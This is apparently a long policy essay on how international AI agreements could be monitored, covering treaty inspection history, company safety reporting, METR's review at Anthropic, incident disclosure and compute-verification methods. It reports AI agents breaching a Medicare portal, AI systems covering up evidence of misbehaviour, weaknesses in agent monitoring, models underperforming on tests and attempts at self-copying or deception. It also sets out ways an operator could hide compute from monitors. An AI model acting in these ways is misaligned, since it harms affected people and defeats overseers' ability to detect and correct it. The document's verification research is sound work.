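Two governments can inspect each other. For 13 years, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. With a hundred parties, mutual inspection becomes unmanageable, and a rival's finding is easy to dismiss as political. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies accounted for 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violator, but only 21% of all mechanisms.

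Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, at 8 to 9 times the rate of parties inspecting each other. The main reason may be that a permanent organisation can afford to install equipment and employ staff to read the data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely first on continuous monitoring, with site visits as a backup.

Twenty-one institutional mechanisms are a small sample for that conclusion. If, hypothetically, 9 of those 21 used remote monitoring and 4 of the other 78 did, the ratio of the two rates would be 8.4. Classifying just one more of the 78 as using remote monitoring would cut it to 6.7. The database also describes what treaties provide for, so a challenge inspection that nobody requests counts as much as a camera that has run for decades.

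Selection bias is the more serious problem, as it was for the studies of ratification. Governments write inspections into treaties when they expect inspections to work and can tolerate the intrusion. They leave inspections out of other treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, or sign no treaty. So how often past agreements used a method shows what states found acceptable for missiles and reactors, but not how well it would work for a technology where the same building can have both civilian and military uses.

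A separate analysis coded 128 agreements in the same database for how much the monitor may see, how much work compliance requires, and how far an inspected state can challenge a finding. The first two rose almost together, while the power to challenge findings lagged behind both. Multilateral agreements tended to offer more consultation but weaker inspection than bilateral ones.

Standard nuclear safeguards agreements send most disputes to arbitration, but not disputes over a finding by the International Atomic Energy Agency's board that it cannot rule out diversion of nuclear material. The state may put its case to the board, whose members are governments with their own interests. A suspected state could use a right of appeal to delay action for months, but a government that cannot appeal a mistaken finding has a better excuse for shutting inspectors out.

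A count of treaty clauses also doesn't show which states they bind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agreement that followed this pattern would be nearly useless, because the United States and China have most of what needs inspecting.

### Three inspections or seven

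Even a well-designed monitor will miss some violations, and governments have to decide how many they can accept. The 1963 dispute over whether a nuclear test ban needed three or seven inspections a year shows that science can do little to settle that question. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the inspections were for doubtful cases. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a technical expert.

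A simple calculation shows why experts could not have chosen between them. Suppose there are 50 tremors of uncertain cause a year, some of them secret tests, and inspectors pick sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit its site.

| Secret tests in the year | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

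Real inspectors would do better, because they would start with the most suspicious tremors. Even so, either number would give a fair chance of exposing a long series of tests but little protection against a single one. Whether seven is enough therefore depends on whether one undetected test would matter. One undetected nuclear test probably would not have changed the balance of power in 1963, but one undetected AI training run might, so governments could reasonably demand a much higher detection rate for AI than they needed for nuclear tests.

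Opponents of an agreement can also exploit the remaining doubt. Daley takes the example of cavity decoupling from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state using this technique muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a huge underground chamber. The technique was real, but its usefulness for cheating depended on the geology and on whether anybody noticed the digging. Opponents of a test ban assumed the easiest conditions for cheating and treated any remaining chance of it as fatal, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a chamber unseen.

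Joint experiments can narrow such arguments before diplomats take fixed positions. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Its work was easier because underground explosions produced much the same ground motion in the 1990s as in the 1970s.

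## The record so far: how AI commitments have been monitored

AI commitments already have versions of the periodic report, the shadow report and the complaint. Most of these are less than three years old, and companies do most of the reporting. They share some of the treaty bodies' problems, such as patchy reports and reviewers who cannot see the evidence. But in autumn 2026 one company gave outside researchers eleven weeks of access to its internal data, far more than a government gives a treaty body.

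### A convention that nobody reports under yet

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights, according to the Council of Europe (2026), the 46-country organisation that drew it up. Governments began signing it in September 2024, and it has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. The Dutch government's treaty register lists only the European Union as having ratified it by October 2026 (Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

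The convention will enter into force about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. If four more signatories, three of them members, had ratified in December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027. Each party's first report is due within two years of joining, so in that case the first reports could have arrived as late as spring 2029. A slow start is not unusual for a treaty; the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights took more than nine years to enter into force.

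Parties to the convention will report to a conference of the parties, which consists of government representatives. The convention has no committee of independent experts and no procedure for individual petitions. Its monitoring is therefore more like the Universal Periodic Review than like a treaty body. Carraro's respondents found the review better at creating pressure than at describing countries accurately.

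The convention also leaves out much of the activity that a monitor of frontier AI would want to know about. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly does not cover research on unreleased systems. A secret training run would probably fall under one or both of these exemptions.

Each party can decide how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them. The EU will rely on its own AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". These differences will make the parties' reports hard to compare when they arrive.

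### What companies report about themselves

Companies started reporting sooner than governments because nobody had to ratify anything first.

| Framework | Who reports | Who receives the reports | What happens to a company that does not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | The public | Nothing beyond criticism |
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework (2025) | Any AI developer that volunteers | The OECD, which publishes them | Nothing |
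| EU code of practice (2025) | Companies that signed | The EU's AI Office, largely in confidence | Possible fines under the AI Act |

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct through the Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire and published the first answers in April 2025. Twenty organisations had replied, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese telecoms companies, but not Meta or xAI. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), its study of the first round, describes what the organisations said they were doing and does not grade them. The answers resemble the periodic reports that states send to the UN treaty bodies, except that no committee questions the organisations about them.

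The Seoul commitments were more specific. In May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Four more companies joined later, making 20. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found twelve published frameworks to assess, so about 60% of the signatories had done what they promised. That rate is higher than most human rights committees achieve, but the companies only had to publish one document.

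Most of the documents were thin. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria, many taken from industries with long experience of managing dangerous technology. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. The criteria ask for much more than the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score shows a weak framework but not necessarily a broken commitment.

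In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept an older set of promises, made to the US government in 2023. The average score was little more than half the maximum, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). A zero means only that the company had disclosed nothing relevant, and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. Outsiders who depend on published material can't distinguish such a company from one with poor security, and a committee has the same difficulty with an 80-page government report.

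Companies can also report late. Google publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model, which was rather sparse, about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Three weeks would be a very short delay for a report to a UN treaty body, but this promise was meant to inform people about a model before they depended on it.

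The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the three backed by law. Companies that sign the safety chapter give the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models before they sell it in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still meet the AI Act's underlying duties. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

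No treaty body has ever had powers like these. Under the deterrence model, they could make both detection and consequences much more likely. It is too early to know whether the Commission will use them, particularly against American companies that the US government supports. Because companies send most of their reports in confidence, nobody outside the AI Office can judge how complete the reports are. By contrast, anyone can read the reports that governments send to the treaty bodies, but no official in Geneva can test them.

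### Ratings from outside

Several independent groups grade AI companies, and their ratings serve much the same purpose as shadow reports. The best-known ratings are probably those in the AI Safety Index, published by the American Future of Life Institute. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, and the highest grade was C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so a company can object that it is partisan, as Dutch and New Zealand officials objected to activists.

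*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, measures only how much companies disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from a stricter test rather than greater secrecy, because the researchers revised their indicators and assessed a somewhat different group of companies. Fariss identified the same problem in torture scores, and it appeared in this index within three editions.

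Neither index has inspectors, so raters can establish whether a company has published a policy on a given risk, but they usually have to trust that the company follows it.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, has had more access. It began by reviewing Anthropic's own risk reporting. Anthropic supplied the unredacted text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and for another review published in March 2026 (METR 2026).

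The third review, of a report from February 2026, was the most critical. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to prove much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version. Treaty bodies review periodic reports in roughly the same way, but their members cannot see the underlying data and would wait years for a correction.

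From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team worked with Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team interviewed Anthropic's employees about fifteen times and examined figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at about two and a half full-time staff. Over the whole period, that amounts to about 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with about six weeks for the review of one country at the UN human rights office's usual staffing.

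The team concluded, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

However, readers can check only part of the argument for these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could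 not discuss.

The remaining public evidence is mainly an analysis of a combined benchmark score. In METR's main version, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so someone with only the public evidence could believe that very little had changed.

The access did reveal information that was missing from the public documents. In August, Anthropic's public risk report had stated that AI was making the company's research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

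The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged that the public report had understated the acceleration and that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) went further, arguing from the published figures that the threshold had been passed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review and had not seen the redacted evidence.

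In the same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had done so. The company based this statement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR's work may have hastened the announcement, but the first filing suggests that Anthropic was already close to making it.

This promise was unusually easy to check because it contained a number. Even so, the result depended on which earlier period was used for comparison and on whether progress on well-specified tasks represents progress in general. Most safety promises contain no number. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, since companies do not yet make standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. The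 UN committees create the same problem for themselves when they ask for "adequate policy measures".

### Access that depends on consent

METR's assessment was monitoring with exceptional access, but it was only partly verification, because Anthropic supplied the records and could decline individual requests. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Interviewing the people who produced the figures makes a crude lie difficult, but it protects less well against a company that prepares carefully. METR warned in 2025 that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

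Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has compared resident evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff.

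The objection about authority seems to me decisive for any system that has to work even when a company won't cooperate, and the objection about independence less so.

METR took no money from Anthropic for the work, only free use of its models, and it has publicly criticised the company's reports at least twice this year. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the rule that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, who besides METR include Accenture, a consultancy, and SecureBio, another non-profit. States also elect the members of the treaty bodies that review them, but no single state can pick its own reviewers.

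Consent also determines which companies outsiders learn about, and a company with more to hide can decline to invite reviewers. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes several inside reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI and none at Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. States likewise choose whether to accept individual petitions.

A company that agrees to outside review can still limit who sees the evidence. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a letter with the same date and title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons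 for not publishing the full report don't justify withholding it from a committee that would not publish it either. His argument is good because Anthropic had already shown the same material to METR in confidence, although MPs may be more likely to leak it than a small research team.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Under a subpoena, Anthropic could no longer choose what to show. The treaty bodies got most of their results through people inside a country who could put pressure on its government, and a legislature with legal powers could put similar pressure on a company to help an outside evaluator.

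Governments can be as secretive as companies. Under a voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, American officials can examine the most capable models before release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration would not disclose how the framework works. Foreign governments therefore have no way to know how good the tests are. A party to a human rights treaty would at least have to send a description to the treaty body in Geneva.

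### Incidents that companies disclose late

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of them months later. No government has voluntarily admitted so much under a human rights treaty in so short a time. But the number is hard to interpret, because a company that looks for misbehaviour and publishes what it finds will appear worse than one that does neither, and because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases it left out.

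An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". In theory, this violation should have been easy to monitor, because the victim was a state that could complain. But Dai's argument about trade assumes that victims notice the harm, as exporters notice a tariff. That assumption held for Hugging Face, which noticed in July, but not for Australia.

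The evidence is also more fragile than in human rights, because an AI incident may leave only a computer log, whereas a prisoner can remember a beating. METR warned in October that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that companies should protect their logging tools. Its staff had tested the internal monitoring of agents at Anthropic in March and, with a researcher from Redwood Research, at OpenAI in October. Each test took three weeks and found new weaknesses. A company could therefore report every incident it knows about and still miss some.

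A few jurisdictions have rules on reporting AI incidents. The EU code gives signatories five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A California law in force since January 2026 sets a general deadline of 15 days, but it defines critical incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. Even a company that met the European deadline would have informed the AI Office rather than the Australian government, because no rule obliges a developer to notify the government harmed by its model.

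In Britain, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, wrote to the minister for AI in September about the Hugging Face break-in. She asked which reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Later that month, Byrne's committee proposed asking Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic whether they would accept mandatory reporting, including reports of models trying to copy themselves or deceive people (UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)).

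### Whistleblowers

Dozens or hundreds of employees might know about a forbidden training run. They are the closest equivalent in AI to the witnesses the human rights committees depend on.

The EU's AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People who work for or with a developer can send it documents in any official EU language, anonymously if they wish, and answer follow-up questions through a secure mailbox. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation by their employers. California law protects staff whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents, and requires large developers to offer an internal channel for anonymous reports.

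Under these arrangements, unlike with individual petitions, a whistleblower does not have to be a victim or go through the national courts first, and the AI Office can investigate and the Commission can impose a fine. But a petitioner eventually gets a published decision on whether the state broke the treaty, whereas a tip to a regulator may leave no public record. The European protection is only four months old, so it is too early to tell whether people trust the channel or whether their reports lead to anything.

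Reprisals in this industry are mostly financial. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. This is far milder than what happened to Cao Shunli, but the sums were large enough to keep many people quiet. An engineer in San Francisco who reports concerns about an American employer to EU regulators can hardly count on European law for protection, and an engineer in Beijing can count on it even less.

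## Feasibility studies: what an AI monitor could check for itself

If insiders stay silent, a monitor has to rely on evidence it can collect itself. Most researchers who have looked for such evidence start with chips, which are much harder to copy or hide than algorithms.

An inspector with access to a data centre could check, without trusting the operator, how many chips it contains, how much electricity they use, how much data goes in and out, and whether repeating a computation from the operator's logs gives the recorded result. Together, these checks may be enough to test compliance with a limit on the size of training runs, which governments could write into a treaty, but they don't measure safety.

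### Checking that no training run exceeded a limit

Proposals usually measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four would forbid training above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest limit comes from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

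An earlier paper by two MIRI researchers, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes how to check such a limit. Combined with later work on instruments, the procedure is roughly as follows.

1. **Declare.** Each government lists its AI chips and their locations. The monitor compares the list with chip makers' records, which is manageable because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors.
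2. **Count.** Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed.
3. **Meter.** Instruments outside the chips record power use and network traffic. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions.
4. **Log.** The operator records every job and gives the monitor a digital fingerprint of the record, so that later changes would show.
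5. **Re-run.** The monitor picks logged jobs at random and repeats them on computers that both sides trust.
6. **Add up.** The monitor subtracts the confirmed work from everything the chips could have done. If too little is left over for a forbidden run, the claim holds for that site.

The last step, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, resembles how nuclear inspectors take stock of uranium. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Each can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in a common number format, or about 1.12 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Suppose also that the limit is 10²⁴ operations and the inspectors examine a 90-day period.

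| | Operator's declaration | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 10,400 |
| Chip-hours available | 21.60 million | 22.46 million |
| Chip-hours of confirmed work and idle time | 20.80 million | 20.80 million |
| Chip-hours unexplained | 0.80 million | 1.66 million |
| Largest run possible in the unexplained hours | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |

If the operator's figures were right, it did not have enough computing power for a forbidden training run. With the 400 extra chips, it had enough for a run almost twice the limit. This does not prove that anybody trained a forbidden model, since the extra chips may have been in storage all quarter. But the operator now has a discrepancy to explain, which the monitor found without a leaked document.

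Much depends on which operations the treaty counts. The A100 is twice as fast in a coarser number format, and if the treaty counts those operations too, even the declared figures would allow a run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Negotiators would have to settle such definitions before the first inspection.

Random sampling keeps re-running manageable. If 1% of the logged jobs are false and inspectors re-run 300 jobs chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false job (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), assuming a re-run always exposes a false entry. The chip count and the meters matter because sampling cannot find work that the operator left out of the log.

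### How well the instruments work

A power meter is an obvious instrument because every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies widely with the kind of work and the chip's settings, which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity (more than 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format). An operator could hide at least 41%. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and the rules restricted the operator in other ways, the figure fell to 5.9%.

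For the invented data centre, 5.9% of capacity over 90 days is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still above the limit. So, at least for a limit this low, a power meter is useful mainly as one check among several.

Results are much better for identifying what kind of work a chip is doing than for measuring how much. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. The detector was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This is real progress, because *Hardware-Level Governance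 of AI Compute* (2026) noted as recently as April that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain and a real monitor would compare chips before contacting anyone. The trial also used a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. If that recording is corrupt, the detector can miss training without any sign of a problem, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording themselves.

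Network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data on a cable, look cheap by comparison. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the facility's price. Taps on the much heavier traffic between chips inside it would have to be built up gradually.

A treaty could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, allowing groups of 128 chips that are closely linked to one another but have only slow links to other chips. Such groups could still run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Officials can inspect cables more easily than computations, much as the ballast tanks required on oil tankers were easier to check than the discharge limits they replaced.

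Any of these methods will sometimes give a wrong answer, and the institution has to decide in advance how to respond. A mismatch between a log and a repeat of the logged computation may come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that cheats will pass off violations as malfunctions if the monitor ignores malfunctions, while an agreement that treats every malfunction as a violation will soon collapse. Cankaya proposes a fixed sequence of increasingly intrusive questions that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Nobody has yet worked out that sequence in detail.

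### What is ready and what still needs research

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the broadest assessment so far. They deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard: developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI, and a treaty might have to cover those uses. Under these assumptions, they judged that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons.

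Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reached a similar conclusion from the literature and 18 expert interviews. They propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but expect that a determined state could get past the technical layers until substantial further research is done.

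| Method | State of development | Time the researchers expect |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Available | Almost none (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Available, but of uncertain effect | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Prototypes | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
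| Secure monitoring processor added to existing chips | Design | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
| New monitoring features inside chips | Research | Several years before enough chips have them (Harack and colleagues) |

The value of six layers depends on how independent they are. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88%. But whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence sources all depend on people being willing to talk. If a government can silence them all at once, those three layers add little more than one would, and the chance of exposure drops to about 76%.

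In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's existing tools and assessed whether each was feasible technically, institutionally, politically and in the near term. Of three worked examples, a shared database of public information scored high, voluntary reporting by companies scored medium, and a complete hardware inventory for each data centre scored low. The agency's version of the database collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to review. Independent researchers could build one for AI without needing permission.

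Counting chips is technically the easiest check, but Krawec gave it a low score because no organisation has the authority to demand the list of chips. Counting therefore cannot start without a political decision, while much of the research concerns later steps.

Researchers from the United States and China have begun to work on this together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In the procedure above, visits by inspectors would probably belong to the first, re-running logged jobs to the second, and taps and meters to the third. According to the paper, the methods differ in maturity, and officials and companies would have to help test them. I think its call for research that both countries can trust is the most useful part, because a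 device that only Americans have examined is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

Trials outside the laboratory are at an early stage. In July 2026, staff at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes one such tool, a pilot the firm is building to re-run logged work on a rack of H200 chips fitted with network taps.

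Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding test. Lucid, a start-up, is fitting monitoring equipment to 16 H100 chips in a government-funded research institute, and the institute's specialists will try to defeat it. Lucid does not see their plan in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. One target of the 18-month project is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. At the invented data centre, a 10% error would be 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

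Lucid acknowledges that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody knows how to extend the system to 100,000. It also cites Amodo's review of the field, which found good progress on the algorithms for re-running work but graded three other areas as "not on track": the security of the computers that would re-run it, the installation of taps and the auditing of sites. On this evidence, the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues describe have barely begun.

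### What the checks would miss

Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail at hidden sites. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study and assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the site.

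A site that monitors cannot recognise in satellite images may still be large enough to break a strict limit. An H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. That threshold is about one six-hundredth of the size that monitors can reliably find in satellite images.

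A more promising approach is to track chips from the factory so that few reach a hidden site. This works well for new chips but less well for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owner through public sources. They expect further work to trace most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

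Dispersed training also makes the accounting harder. In the example, a single site could have 0.8 million unexplained chip-hours and stay within the limit. Twenty such sites together could run 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, eighteen times the limit. A monitor would have to add up unexplained hours across a whole country, and perhaps several allied ones, instead of clearing sites one at a time.

None of these instruments can detect better algorithms, because they count operations and don't measure what the operations achieve. Governments could lower the limit every year or two to keep pace, but a lower limit would cover smaller sites, which are the hardest to find. I see no technical solution to this. A compute limit can probably gain some years but cannot be the permanent basis of an agreement.

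A monitor would also struggle to check for itself how companies use models they already have. METR needed interviews and internal records to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a count of chips would not have helped. Cankaya argues that total compute is too coarse a measure for most rules governments might want, and that the hardest violation to detect is the forbidden use of a permitted model. Detecting it would require records of the model's inputs and outputs, which are among the most sensitive information a company has. Scher and Thiergart add that a monitor can track use only if it knows where every copy of the model is, so operators would have to keep models inside a few heavily guarded data centres.

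With the right equipment, a monitor could confirm that a company ran the declared safety test on the declared model and reported the true score, but it could not confirm in the same way that the test was any good. A test may miss the dangerous ability, or a model may perform below its real level. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, AI capabilities were still advancing faster in 2026 than evaluators' ability to test them. Baker and colleagues also distinguish verifying compliance with a technical rule from showing that the rule reduces the risk. A monitor that certified tests without experts to judge them could give official approval to a weak test.

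### Inspecting without learning the secrets

Governments and companies will resist most of these checks because inspections could give rivals valuable information that they might otherwise try to steal. The logs that prove a training run was small also contain the model's design, the training data and perhaps customers' conversations or military work.

Most of the proposed remedies build on the digital fingerprint in step 4, a short string calculated from the data, which cryptographers call a commitment. Nobody can work back from the string to the data, but any change to the data would produce a different string. The operator can therefore hand over the fingerprint today, keep the data, and later prove that it has not altered them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that would fingerprint all the data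 entering and leaving a data centre.

A computer must eventually examine the data behind the fingerprint, and the proposals differ on where. Harack and colleagues favour a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, which both sides would build, guard and inspect together. The operator would send encrypted data there, an agreed program would check them, and only the verdict would leave the centre. Each side might keep the right to wipe the machines if it feared a break-in. They think construction could start now, but no robust solution to the security problems is publicly known.

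Cankaya's system overview describes a design in which the data would never leave the operator's site, even in encrypted form. The monitor would choose random samples from the fingerprints, and the operator would feed the matching data into a sealed on-site computer room. Several computers from different suppliers would repeat each calculation, so that neither side had to trust the other's chips. The equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

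Governments would probably find Cankaya's version easier to accept, since few would send military data abroad protected only by encryption. But the monitor would then depend on equipment in a building its adversary owns, and would need guards or cameras there all the time. Some leading chips already offer a third option, confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can read. It could be in use much sooner, but both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and China has little reason to trust an American one.

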